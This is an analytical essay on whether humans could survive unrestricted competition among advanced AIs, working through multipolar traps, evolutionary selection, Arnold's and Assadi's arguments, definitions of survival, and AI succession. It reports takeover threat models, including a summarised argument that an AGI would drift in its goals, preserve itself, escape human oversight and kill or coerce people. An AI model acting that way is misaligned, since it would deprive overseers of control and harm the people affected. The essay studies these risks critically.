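# Whether anyone could survive full competition among advanced AIs, and what the argument assumes

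## The claim and where it comes from

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that if many advanced AI systems compete without limits, humans will die out, even if the first of those systems are well disposed toward them. They reason that an AI that spends resources on keeping people alive is at a disadvantage against one that does not.

Most writing on the dangers of AI concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The argument about competition assumes that engineers have partly solved this problem and that the early AIs are decent enough. It predicts that harm comes later, from rivalry among these AIs and their successors. The argument is theoretical and draws on economics and evolutionary biology. It concerns systems that could run an economy without human help and could copy and redesign themselves.

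### Several powers or one

A multipolar scenario is a future in which several AIs, or several powers backed by AI, hold influence and none controls the rest. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as does its opposite, "singleton". Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

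The definition covers more than conventional world governments. A democratic world republic could qualify, and so could a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom also includes a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another and can detect those who do not follow it. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. All singletons can solve coordination problems on a global scale, and the argument about competition is essentially about what happens when nobody has that ability.

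The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) places multipolar scenarios on a sliding scale, from an oligopoly of a few distinct AIs in a semi-stable balance to a "fully diluted" world of almost endlessly many AIs, which might form an orderly market society or become something harsher. Evolutionary reasoning fits the diluted end better, because selection needs many variants to work on, while a handful of AIs that know one another may be able to bargain. Not every multipolar scenario involves full competition, which here means that no authority, agreement or secure defence protects anyone from the consequences of being less competitive. For example, firms in a country with working courts compete, but armed rivals don't usually seize the buildings of a firm that loses customers.

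### A trap with two players

Competition could lead AIs to destroy people even if they like having them around. Suppose that two AIs, A and B, each control a tract of land where people live, and both would prefer the people to live. Each AI starts with 5 units and can either leave its tract alone or build factories over it. Building moves 3 units of business from the rival to the builder. For every tract built over, each AI also loses 2 units, because both lose something they value. The numbers are invented, and A's total comes first in each cell.

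| | B leaves its tract alone | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves its tract alone | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A builds | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B leaves its tract alone, A ends with 6 units by building and 5 by holding back. If B builds, A ends with 1 by building and 0 by holding back. A does better by building in either case, and the same is true for B. Both therefore build and end with 1 unit each, when they could have had 5 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A multipolar trap is the general case, in which any number of parties each make their own best move and all end up worse off than they could have been.

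The result would change if a ruler whom neither AI could defy fined each builder 2 units. Building would then give A 4 instead of 6 when B holds back, and minus 1 instead of 1 when B builds, so holding back would be the better move in both cases. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether anyone can enforce a rule.

The trap works through each AI's choices in response to its incentives. Selection is the change in a population that follows when some heritable traits lead to more copies or more resources than others, and it does not require such choices. Suppose A refuses on principle ever to build, and ends with nothing while B holds 6 units. If each AI makes copies in proportion to what it holds, the next generation consists of copies of B. A's principle has disappeared from the population, although neither AI changed its mind. Writers often switch between these two mechanisms without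 saying so, but a remedy for one may not work against the other. For example, an AI that cannot be tempted escapes the trap but can still be eliminated by selection.

### Rivalry among AIs and the race to build them

The companies and states that develop AI also compete, and a developer that takes time over safety may fall behind one that does not. This is a multipolar trap of its own, and it could lead someone to rush and release a system that nobody can control. The argument about competition among AIs concerns a later stage, when the systems exist and have their own resources.

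Either problem can occur without the other. A reckless race might end with one AI in charge of everything, which would leave people subject to that AI's goals but with no competition among AIs. Careful developers might instead take turns releasing well-tested systems, and those systems and their successors might then compete without limit. A treaty that slowed the race would give people more time in the second case, but it would not determine how the AIs deal with one another later.

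### From star travel to "Moloch"

The economist Robin Hanson first formalised the evolutionary half of the argument in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), a paper about interstellar colonisation. He replaced guesses about the character of advanced civilisations with a selection effect. If nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed star systems, he reasoned, then far enough from the starting point the frontier will belong to colonists who value whatever keeps them there, regardless of what the first colonists cared about.

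In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom applied the same kind of reasoning to minds. The paper describes two ways in which continuing evolution might remove everything people care about while still producing complex and intelligent organisation. In one, digital minds hand over more and more of their mental work to efficient specialised modules, until nobody conscious remains. In the other, conscious minds survive but only work, because play, humour, art and love no longer help anyone to compete. The new element was that a civilisation could lose everything it valued without a war or a malfunction, while becoming steadily more productive. Bostrom proposed a coordinated policy to change what evolution rewards, which under some conditions only a singleton could carry out. His note on singletons repeats the point, and lists Hanson's colonisation race among the problems that a world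 of many independent powers may be unable to solve. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, but warned that one that went bad would take the whole civilisation with it.

Ten years later his book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the multipolar case its own chapter, which added a recognisable economic setting and the speed at which programs can reproduce. Katja Grace's guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 17* (2015), lists the conditions Bostrom assumed: cheap substitutes for human workers, introduced quickly, with little regulation and strong protection of property. Under those conditions wages fall to roughly the price of a machine that does the same job, which may be less than a person needs to live on, and all income goes to the owners of capital. If new minds are also allowed to draw on a common pool of resources, their numbers probably grow until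 resources run short, since selection favours whoever multiplies most. Biological populations face the same pressure in the long run, but programs reproduce far faster.

The chapter did not predict human extinction. If property rights hold, people who own capital become very rich, and Bostrom also thought that population growth was avoidable if parents had to pay for their offspring themselves. To conclude from the chapter that everyone would die, one has to drop its assumption that property is protected.

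In the same year the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published "Meditations on Moloch", which brought the idea to a much wider readership. The essay uses Moloch, a god to whom parents sacrificed their children, as a symbol of any competition in which people can gain an advantage by giving something up. Those who make the sacrifice prosper and the others drop out. Once everyone left has made it, they rank about where they did before, but all are worse off. One of Alexander's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, but its waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so together the farms wipe out their income. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farmer runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches his filter off earns $999 while the others earn $699, and they could also earn more by switching theirs off.

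Alexander collected many cases of this kind, from arms races to university admissions, and claimed that they share one structure. He gave four reasons why the world is not already much worse: spare resources, which allow people to be uncompetitive; physical limits on what anyone can sacrifice, since even a slave-driver must let workers sleep; markets that reward pleasing human customers; and coordination. He thought advanced technology could erode the first three, leaving only coordination to limit the damage. As a solution, he hoped for a superintelligent AI with human values, powerful enough to end such contests for good.

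Hanson, whose model had helped start this line of thought, did not share the alarm. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he replied that Alexander had no empirical or theoretical proof that competition would force our descendants to give up everything they value. He argued that competition had governed life on Earth for four billion years without coming close to destroying all value, and he was content for his descendants' values to change as their world did. He thought trying to put one AI in charge of everything was a much worse gamble. The historical record supports his point about value in general, but it is less reassuring for any particular species, because nearly all the species that took part in that competition are extinct.

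### Arnold's version

The clearest recent statement of the argument is *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong by Raymond Arnold, who writes there as Raemon. "Takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Arnold addresses readers who expect the arrival of superhuman AI to be messy but survivable, with decentralised business carrying on much as before, only faster. Arnold grants these readers nearly everything they hope for, then asks what happens next.

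Arnold assumes that a global halt, or a takeoff under global control, is politically out of reach, but he grants that superintelligent AIs are moderately likely to be somewhat nice. In his scenario, researchers run many experiments on near-human systems and learn a fair amount about slightly stronger ones. They learn to keep some control over superhuman AIs, and use them to build defences that detect and stop any system trying to improve itself explosively. Earth begins as a protected zone. Something like property rights exists, but the AIs run this system through methods of coordination that ordinary humans are too slow to take part in. (Arnold takes this picture from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, where it is called Economics 2.0.) Nobody fully solves alignment before groups of powerful and only partly aligned AIs dominate the solar system.

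From there the argument takes five steps, which Arnold credits largely to Hanson:

- Digital minds are easy to copy and to modify.
- At least one lineage of minds is "grabby", meaning that it sets out to spread rapidly through the universe. One is enough.
- The untapped resources of the solar system eventually run out, and others have taken or are contesting those beyond it.
- No dominant coalition or authority exists.
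- Evolution then acts on whatever entities are copying themselves.

The third step is that abundance delays the trouble. While resources are plentiful, a generous AI can grow alongside a grabby one, and leaving Earth alone sacrifices little. Arnold draws on Hanson's idea that the present is a "dream time". For most of history, population kept pace with food, and people lived near subsistence. In the last few centuries wealth has grown faster than population, and the surplus allows kindness to outsiders and beautiful, inefficient buildings. Such a period ends when some group uses its surplus to multiply. Arnold points out that a few human communities, such as the Hutterites, already aim for very large families. They have not come to dominate, but grabby AIs would pass the trait to their copies, and the grabbier copies would hold more resources. Defence may be easier than attack in the near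 term, but Arnold doubts that any defence would hold in the long term against whoever first took the resources of whole stars and galaxies.

To show how the pressure feels from the inside, he describes playing *Factorio*, a video game in which a stranded traveller must build an industry to leave an inhabited planet. He tried not to harm the natives. He looked for ore away from their colonies, switched to solar power early, and gave up an oil field in the middle of a settlement, which lost him a lot of time. The natives attacked one of his mines anyway, and he caught himself thinking how much easier things would be without their camp. He grants that a game is fiction and adds historical cases: the opium trade forced on a weaker country, the seizure of land across North America, and the division of Africa among European states.

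These cases are good evidence that ordinary human decency often fails to restrain the strong when the weak are in the way. They are weaker evidence for the evolutionary step, because in most of them the people who took already wanted to, and competition did not first have to eliminate anyone. Arnold's argument does not depend on temptation, since he notes that a superintelligence that could edit itself might choose to feel no urge to take from weaker creatures. He worries about the generations after it, all of which would have to remain free of that urge.

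Arnold's guess is that most biological humans die within about 10 to 80 years of such a takeoff. By "die" he means any of several bad ends. People might die out gradually, be uploaded (have their minds transferred to computers) with doubtful consent or none, have to alter themselves beyond recognition to keep up, or flee into deep space in habitats that something later consumes. This timeline looks early for an evolutionary process, but he argues that near the limits of intelligence, events would run hundreds or thousands of times faster than people are used to, so a few decades would contain thousands of years of cultural and evolutionary change. He offers no calculation beyond this, and the multiplier applies more readily to thinking than to building, since a mind that runs a thousand times faster still has to wait for a probe to reach Jupiter. Arnold himself considers 80 years "very unrealistic".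 He thinks the same of the optimistic starting assumptions, so his figures are estimates for a kinder world than the one he expects.

He calls the conclusion a moderately confident guess that he will hold unless new information turns up, and says he has "tons of model uncertainty". He is persuaded because the arguments worry him even with every favourable assumption in place, and because he has not met a convincing reply.

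Superintelligent beings would presumably see that evolution was about to destroy what they cared about, and could agree to prevent it. Arnold thinks they probably would, and that this would count as a solution, but he is unsure they would do so in time. They would have to agree while the AIs that care about anything subtle or humane are still strong enough, together, to impose the agreement. A year's delay might amount to hundreds or thousands of years of subjective time, over many generations of copies. By then some AIs may have stopped caring. Others might still care but be indifferent to whether their successors do, and so see no reason to use resources to preserve the trait. The safeguard would also have to be strong enough to put down every outbreak of hollow, expansionist copying for as long as outbreaks were possible, and wise enough to leave room for strange new things worth having.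 Arnold admits that this sounds like building a god, and says he understands why people distrust such plans.

Arnold argues that even if everything else goes well, humans and most of what they value will be lost unless someone solves some hard alignment problems thoroughly and early.

### A claim of inevitability

The online book *Driven to Extinction* makes a stronger claim. Its first chapter, *The Competitive Engines of AGI-Induced Extinction*, argues that capitalism and geopolitics make the loss of human control nearly inevitable. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across all kinds of thinking.) In its account, a company that keeps strict safety rules loses to one that drops them, a government that slows down fears that another will speed up, and cheaper computing eventually puts AGI within reach of groups that no state controls. The resulting AGI rewrites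 its own goals as it improves. It also comes to protect itself, because any system with a long task must keep existing to finish it, and so it escapes human oversight.

The competition in the chapter's title is between companies and states. In its argument, a single AGI with drifting goals and a motive for self-preservation is enough to cause the disaster, without any selection among AIs. Showing that kind AIs could compete with unkind ones would therefore not refute it, just as preventing goal drift in a single system would not refute Arnold's argument. The chapter also rules out the kind of escape Arnold allows, because it treats any lasting agreement to stop as impossible and assumes a clever enough system will reinterpret any built-in restraint.

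The word "inevitable" is stronger than the chapter's argument supports. In the chapter, a benevolent AGI defends itself against frightened humans either by killing some of them or by taking complete control of their lives, and in the second case people survive without freedom. The chapter then concedes that such an AGI might find a way to survive without coercion, and asks whether the reader would bet humanity on it. That is a serious reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the outcome is certain.

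### The argument in five premises

Arnold explains how unlimited rivalry among AIs could arise, but does not fully explain why it would kill people, or why an AI that falls behind could not go on sheltering a few billion humans on one small planet. Once those gaps are filled, the argument needs all five of its premises to be true. If each is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 33 per cent. Rejecting any premise removes this reason for expecting people to die, though they might still die in some other way.

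1. Nothing limits the competition. No ruler, agreement or secure defence allows an AI to be less competitive without paying for it.
2. Keeping humans alive costs something that humans cannot repay. People need land, energy and a tolerable climate, all of which have other uses, and nothing they can offer in return covers the expense.
3. Those who bear the cost lose ground, and the loss accumulates. A single payment would hardly matter. But an AI whose holdings shrink by 1 per cent relative to its rival's in every period has, after 500 periods, less than a hundredth of what the rival has.
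4. Those who lose ground cannot hold what humans need. A small share of a vast economy might still include the Earth, so the stronger parties must also be able and willing to take it.
5. This lasts long enough to finish. Nobody ends the contest, by agreement or by conquest, while there are still people left to save.

Conclusion: no humans survive.

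## What "fully competitive" and "survivable" have to mean

The argument assumes unlimited competition and concludes that no humans survive. Both the assumption and the conclusion can describe very different worlds, so two people may seem to disagree about AI when they only mean different things by the same words.

### A future that nobody chose

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an evolutionary future as one in which competitive pressure has led the world to an outcome that nobody decided on and hardly anyone would have wanted. Assadi judges this by what the dominant actors would have chosen before the competition began, had they been able to choose. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied does not count, because those actors might have agreed to it in advance. Competition that someone sets up for a purpose does not count either, as when a country lets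 businesses compete for customers and politicians compete for votes.

His main historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died, or took up farming. Yet early farmers ate worse and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in the history of the human race, but Assadi thinks "mistake" is the wrong word, because nobody made the decision, and a band that refused to farm would only have lost its land to neighbours who did.

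Assadi concedes a weakness in the example in an interview for the podcast Hear This Idea, *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*. Nobody from the period left a record of not wanting to become a farmer, so their preferences are a guess based on how they lived. He adds that farming might even have been the better life, but it would still have been unchosen, and his concept concerns whether anyone had the power to choose. He also bases the test on the preferences of people living before the change. People who live in a future usually find it reasonable, since a society works better when its members like how it works, so their contentment is little evidence that their ancestors would have wanted it.

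Agriculture also shows that many people can survive in an evolutionary future. The human population grew enormously, while hunting and gathering almost disappeared as a way of life.

### Three ways to prevent it

Assadi names three conditions, any one of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future. The first is a world government, which could ban practices that bring a military or economic advantage but that nobody wants to spread. States might gradually give up power to one, or a country whose economy had pulled far ahead might conquer the rest. Britain went from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent with the Industrial Revolution, and a similar jump from 15 per cent could take a country to something like 95. The second is strong multilateral coordination, in which several powers would keep to common limits with no ruler above them, as the fishers of Alanya in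 Turkey did by taking turns at numbered fishing spots. The third is a strong defensive advantage, which would let each power ignore its rivals because none of them could take what it had.

None of these is a guarantee. A world government might allow the harmful practices, or it might collapse. Even one that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time the Earth has left as a home for life. But if all three are missing, Assadi sees no way to avoid an evolutionary future, and from this he derives a lower bound on its probability:

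P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the other two)

He gives no numbers. If the probabilities were 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, purely for illustration, the bound would be 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, or about one chance in five. The true figure could be higher, because an evolutionary future might also arise under a world government that did nothing to stop it.

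Assadi wants to show that only someone with very confident beliefs can dismiss the possibility. Dismissing it does take high confidence that at least one of the three conditions will arise, but the confidence in each can be fairly modest. A person who thinks each condition is 80 per cent likely to arise if the earlier ones have not gets 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or less than 1 per cent. The later figures are harder to justify because they apply to worlds where the earlier conditions have not arisen. If states fail to form a world government because they don't trust one another, the same distrust would make a treaty harder to reach. If that raises the chance that the second condition fails to arise from 0.2 to 0.7, the result is 0.028, more than three times as high.

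The bound is about unchosen futures, not extinction. Assadi treats an earlier extinction, or an earlier seizure of power by uncontrolled AIs, as a reason to lower the estimate, since either would come before competition had its full effect. A 10 per cent chance of such an event would reduce 0.21 to 0.21 × 0.9 = 0.189. The first of the argument's five premises is that no ruler, agreement or secure defence exists, and the product of the three factors is also the probability of that premise. Someone who accepted 0.21 for it, and thought each of the other four 80 per cent likely, would put the probability of human extinction by this route at about 0.09.

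An unchosen future might also be a bad one. In *AI Governance*, Allan Dafoe (2020) began with the familiar worry that developers in a race will give up safety for performance. He argued that intense competition can sacrifice any value that conflicts with performance, and suggested privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies as present-day examples. In the long run, he thought, forms of life with bad values, whether countries, companies or autonomous AIs, might spread and lock those values in. He called this permanent loss of much of the future's worth through competitive pressure "value erosion". But competition can also promote a value such as safety, which car makers advertise because buyers pay for it.

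Assadi leaves open how much value an evolutionary future would lose. He notes that fitness and goodness are different properties and that it would be strange if they matched perfectly, though evolution has already produced many good things. Extinction and value erosion can also happen separately. If humans died out but left happy and curious successors, little of value might be lost apart from the humans themselves. A great deal might be lost without extinction if billions of people lived in permanent drudgery.

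### Two readings of "fully competitive"

In Assadi's terms, full competition is a world in which all three conditions are absent. This leaves open how much anyone loses by being less competitive, and how soon. People tend to make one of two assumptions about this.

On a strict reading, a fully competitive world eliminates anything that is less than maximally competitive. It then follows almost by definition that people don't survive unless they contribute at least as much as they use. An AI that gives up anything for the sake of people is less competitive than an otherwise identical AI that gives up nothing, so it disappears, along with the people it protected. Anyone who accepts this reading can dispute little except whether such a world could arise.

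On a loose reading, "fully competitive" means only that there are many rivals and no ruler. This doesn't imply human extinction without the argument's other premises. An AI that spares humans might accept the resulting disadvantage indefinitely, as rich countries keep national parks that they could have mined.

The loose reading describes a future that many people find likely, since it resembles the present with AIs added. But it is the strict reading that supports the conclusion, so someone who accepts the loose reading may mistakenly feel bound to accept the conclusion too.

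Three familiar kinds of competition help separate the two readings. Firms in a country with working courts fit neither, because they have a ruler and a firm can lag behind the best in its trade for decades as long as it covers its costs. When a firm fails, its employees survive, because the law protects people whether or not their employer prospers. Competition among firms is therefore weak evidence about what competition would do to people if nothing protected them separately.

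States come closer to full competition, since no government stands above them. North Korea still exists with an economy about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, although on the strict reading weak states should be gone. Assadi attributes its survival to the artillery it has long aimed at Seoul and the nuclear weapons it has since acquired. States also keep policies that put them at a disadvantage. Many restrict nuclear energy more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. These cases fit the loose reading, and North Korea does not face full competition, because it can defend itself.

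The strict reading is more plausible over longer periods. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe described how pressure from a fitter group eventually reaches all the others, which must either adopt its ways or lose their resources to it. The spread of farming fits that description, but it took thousands of years, during which hundreds of generations of hunter-gatherers lived out their lives.

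Dozens of species of microscopic algae compete for light and a few nutrients in the same water, without courts, treaties or borders. Simple theory predicts that the best competitor for each scarce resource will displace the rest, leaving about as many species as there are scarce resources. In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson called this mismatch "the paradox of the plankton" and suggested that conditions change with the seasons before any species can displace the others. Later ecologists added other causes, such as viruses and grazing animals that hit the most common species hardest.

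Even a contest without any shields need not eliminate every competitor except the strongest. This is only modest comfort for humans, because the algae that persist are all strong competitors under some conditions, and none of them has to support a few billion dependants, as a competitor keeping humanity alive would.

### Whether the strict version could arise

Assadi gives two reasons why the recent past may be a poor guide. First, technology changes so fast that institutions suited to one level of it don't have time to take over before the next level arrives. Second, the surplus wealth of Hanson's "dream time" lets people keep beliefs and habits that do nothing for their survival.

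Both could end. Assadi told Hear This Idea that the laws of nature are fixed and most tasks probably have a best way of being done, so at some point there is little left to improve. Selection could then act on the same set of practices indefinitely. Hutchinson's account of the plankton suggests something similar. If many species coexist because the seasons change, a few might eventually displace the rest in a season that never changed.

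Incomes would also stop growing once technology did, and a rising population could bring everyone back to subsistence. Assadi is unsure whether the human population would rise. One argument is that groups with very large families must eventually make up most of the population, but he recommends a research note that disputes it. The case is simpler for digital minds because anyone can copy them, so a few enthusiastic copiers would be enough to increase the population, whatever the majority preferred.

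It is also unclear whether "maximally competitive" refers to anything definite. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that competitiveness need not be a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land, and strategies can form loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Competition might therefore never settle on one winner, even if technology stopped changing. But variety among the winners would help humans only if some of the winners spared them.

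The strict reading is therefore best taken as a limit that a world might approach over a long time. The argument for extinction requires only that competitive pressure be strong enough, for long enough, to remove the protectors of one vulnerable species.

### Who or what would survive

"Survivable" is just as vague. It could mean that biological humans are still alive, or that humans still hold power. It could also mean that the only survivors are descendants who began as people and have since uploaded or altered themselves, or only AIs that carry human values. Arnold's forecast counted uploading with doubtful consent as death, though other writers might call it a kind of survival.

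Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, draw the line with more care. They distinguish four bad outcomes over a period of a few thousand years:

- extinction, which leaves no human life at all
- near-extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in the human population
- loss of autonomy, in which AIs are so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny
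- loss of control, in which AIs rule politically but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives

They count everything except mere loss of control as a failure to survive. They add that readers may substitute their own terms, but that the stricter the notion of doom, the lower its probability. Two people who put the chance of doom at 20 per cent may therefore hold quite different views if only one of them counts loss of autonomy as doom.

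"Disempowerment" means that humans lose the ability to shape what happens, whether or not they stay alive. The term applies equally to a comfortable pensioner and to a slave, so showing that humans would be disempowered does not show that they would be miserable, let alone extinct.

Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. If parents hire a guard to watch over their sleeping children, the guard does the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. The children don't need to be good at guarding.

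In the same way, biological humans could be hopeless workers in an advanced economy, as Carlsmith expects, and still live well if AIs did the work, guided by human values. "Can humans compete?" is therefore a separate question from "Can human values compete?", and the argument about competition works only if the answer to both is no. Carlsmith calls this picture strange because it assumes that a person's values can be separated from the person and given to a machine to pursue. But it explains how humans could lose one role and keep another. The table applies this picture to three hard cases and to outright replacement.

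| Outcome | Are biological humans alive? | Do humans hold power? | Do human values direct events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs keep people in a protected reserve | Yes | At most inside it | Only if the keepers share them |
| Everyone uploads voluntarily | No | Perhaps, if uploads count as human | At first |
| People stay rich on 1% of world income | Yes | A little | To a small extent |
| AIs with human values replace people | No | No | Yes |

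In the reserve, AIs set aside some territory, perhaps the whole Earth, and leave people to live there. By Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's standard, the residents survive if they run their own lives, but not if the AIs decide everything that matters. Either way, the residents depend on protection they do not control. Assadi's example of a group with a natural defence is the Andamanese, some of whom still hunt and gather on islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers once had no ships that could reach them. Ships can reach them now, and outsiders stay off North Sentinel Island largely because of Indian law, along with the islanders' hostility to visitors. Under full competition, no such law would protect a reserve.

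Voluntary uploading is harder to classify. If a scan destroys the brain and a computer then runs the mind, no biological person is left, yet everyone involved may feel that they have survived. Uploading may also be less voluntary than it sounds. If those who stay biological keep falling behind, each person may have good reason to upload even though most would have preferred a world where nobody had to. Hunter-gatherers who took up farming made a similar choice.

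Uploading would not end the competition either. An upload that spends time on music and friends is at a disadvantage against one that edits those interests out, so the argument about human-sparing AIs also applies to uploaded people. Partial measures may not last long either. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), recalls that for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs alone. Humans now add nothing to such teams. Alexander expects any advantage for human-machine hybrids to end before people can truly merge with AI.

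The third case separates wealth from influence. Suppose that the world economy grows a thousandfold while humans keep 1 per cent of its income. If the human population stays the same, average income is ten times today's. People are rich, but they have lost most of their influence. Even if their share then halved every time the economy doubled, their total income would stay level while their influence fell towards nothing. A falling share therefore need not be fatal, but it becomes so if those who own the rest can take what humans have left, or can bid up the price of land and energy until people cannot afford them.

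### Whether replacement would be a loss

Hanson rejects the assumption that the last row of the table describes a disaster. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for Quillette, he argues that future AIs will be our descendants, though people fear them as if they were an invading alien species. He uses "genes" to mean whatever codes for the behaviour of a person and their descendants, and holds that most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA, for at least ten thousand years. He adds that people are now giving AIs tendencies such as awe, laughter, love, music, law and democracy, and that AIs that help build better AIs will tend to pass these on.

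He compares fearing AI to proposing that nobody should ever leave the Earth because people in space would one day outnumber those at home and might kill them. He argues that before anyone lives in space, it makes no evolutionary sense to favour one kind of descendant and be hostile to another.

Hanson himself allows that once both groups exist, it might make sense to promote one's own side, which limits his analogy. The argument about competition concerns that stage, when AIs and people share a solar system and have uses for the same land and energy. The analogy may be a reason to create AIs, but it is much less useful to the people who then have to live alongside them.

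In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson defends his use of the word "descendants". He writes that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant of something is a similar future thing that it causes, and that this applies literally to AIs. He accepts that, by this definition, a kicked pebble's descendants include the pebbles it knocks forward, and a novel's include the novels it influences. He thinks the descendants most worth favouring are those that inherit more of our features, need our support most, do least harm to other descendants and are likely to spread widely. He expects advanced AIs to score well on these criteria. But AIs that drove humans to extinction would score badly on harm, since our children are descendants too.

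Some commenters on the post objected that a definition cannot determine what people should care about. Instinct and tradition have led people to love their children, and calling AIs descendants does not make people love them too. This seems right as a reply to the argument that relies on the word "descendants", but it does not answer Hanson's other argument, that AIs may inherit the things people value.

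People disagree about how much of those values would have to carry over. In his reply to Alexander on Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagines descendants who communicate by text, stop talking aloud and lose most of their interest in music, though they enjoy other arts. He doubts that this would be terrible, and asks at what level of abstraction values have to stay the same. In an exchange Frank Lantz gives in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a questioner named Katja tries to answer. She would not mind if she stopped liking broccoli, but she wants to keep the underlying value of having food she likes. She suggests that AIs that want only profit would be a worrying change. Hanson answers that people already want profit, and she replies that they want it as a means to something else, such as being liked.

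This exchange matters here because turning a means into an end is one of the changes that competition might favour. Hanson predicts in the Overcoming Bias post that, given further competition, our descendants will come to value reproduction directly and in the abstract, after which their values need never change again. For someone who cares about love or music for their own sake, this would be the loss that the argument warns of. AIs might also lose human values without any selection. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* raises the possibility that AIs which keep learning from one another will drift at random, in which case almost any change would take them away from the values they started with.

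In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument against those who fear AI. On this account, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be readier to kill and steal, and to have values that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson thinks neither expectation is true, so he suspects the extra fear comes from arbitrary loyalty to one's own group. Carlsmith notes that this conclusion depends on whether those expectations really are false.

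This charge applies less to the argument about competition than to most, because the argument does not assume that AIs are worse than people. It would apply equally to uploaded humans who could copy and edit themselves. The motives of people who welcome AI successors can also be questioned. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the idea of AIs as worthy heirs spreads partly because it relieves a tension for people who build AI and want to be on the right side of history. That may help explain why the idea is popular, but it is not evidence about whether the idea is true.

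Alexander thinks succession could be acceptable on certain conditions. In Astral Codex Ten he asks whether the successors would be conscious, whether they would be distinct individuals, and whether they would have anything like art, philosophy and curiosity. He fears that ruthless optimisation for a specific goal could strip out some of these. Even if the answers were all yes, he would object to AIs replacing people by force. He compares this to a fleet of advanced aliens, with hopes and dreams like ours, coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He argues that humans would be right to resist, because the rights to life, liberty and property do not depend on who is more advanced. He would be most willing to accept AI successors that did not want to replace people by force.

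People who chose to have no children and left the world to AIs they admired would meet that last condition. The argument about competition predicts a different outcome, because its fourth premise is that stronger parties take what humans need to live.

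## Whether humans could still pay for what they need

The argument's second premise is that keeping people alive costs something they cannot repay. If they could repay it, an AI would lose nothing by dealing with them, and competition would not favour AIs that refused. A person can pay as long as

wages + income from property + transfers ≥ price of subsistence

Subsistence here means the food, water and shelter that a body needs. Transfers are payments, such as welfare and charity, that people receive without having to work or own anything. Low wages alone don't mean starvation, since most children and pensioners earn no wages and live on transfers or income from what they own.

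Somebody has to fund a transfer, however. An AI that feeds people out of kindness is a human-sparing AI, one that accepts some cost to leave humans alive or to support them. This is the cost that the premise describes. A tax on AIs needs an authority to collect it, and under full competition there is none. Without transfers, people would have to pay for what they need from their wages and property.

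### What one person costs

An adult needs about 2,500 kilocalories of food a day, or a steady 120 watts. That is less than many desktop computers draw, but growing the food takes a lot of land. The world has roughly 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, or a fifth of a hectare per person. Averaged over day and night, about 400 kilowatts of sunlight falls on that plot. Crops turn it into 120 watts of food, whereas solar panels over half the plot would produce about 40 kilowatts of electricity. An AI that leaves the plot to a farmer therefore gives up more than 300 times the energy the person eats. Crops also take most of the fresh water people use, which power stations and data centres need for cooling.

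Competition for land between solar power and crops hardly affects food prices today, because the world has far more farmland than it needs to meet demand for solar electricity. At American farm rents of around $400 a hectare, a fifth of a hectare costs about $80 a year. Solar panels on that land, producing an average of 40 kilowatts, would bring in about $17,500 a year at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, before the cost of the panels. Solar companies already outbid farmers for some fields, but they stop when they run out of customers for the power. A growing population of AIs would keep increasing demand for it.

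Technology could also make people cheaper to feed. A factory that turned electricity into food with 10 per cent efficiency would need 1.2 kilowatts per person. Supplying that power would take about 30 square metres of solar panels, compared with the 2,000 square metres needed to feed a person with crops. Land might become much more expensive while each person needed much less of it, so the price of subsistence could rise or fall.

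### What comparative advantage guarantees

People who expect humans to keep earning a living often appeal to comparative advantage. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The same reasoning applies to a person and an AI.

Suppose an AI can draw 100 designs or clean 10 rooms in an hour, while a person can draw 1 design or clean 1 room. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 designs for each room it cleans, while the person gives up only 1. If the AI gives the person 5 designs per room, it gets the room for half the designs it would have given up by cleaning it itself, and the person gets five times as many designs as they could have drawn in that hour. Both would still gain if the AI's speed at each job were multiplied by a million.

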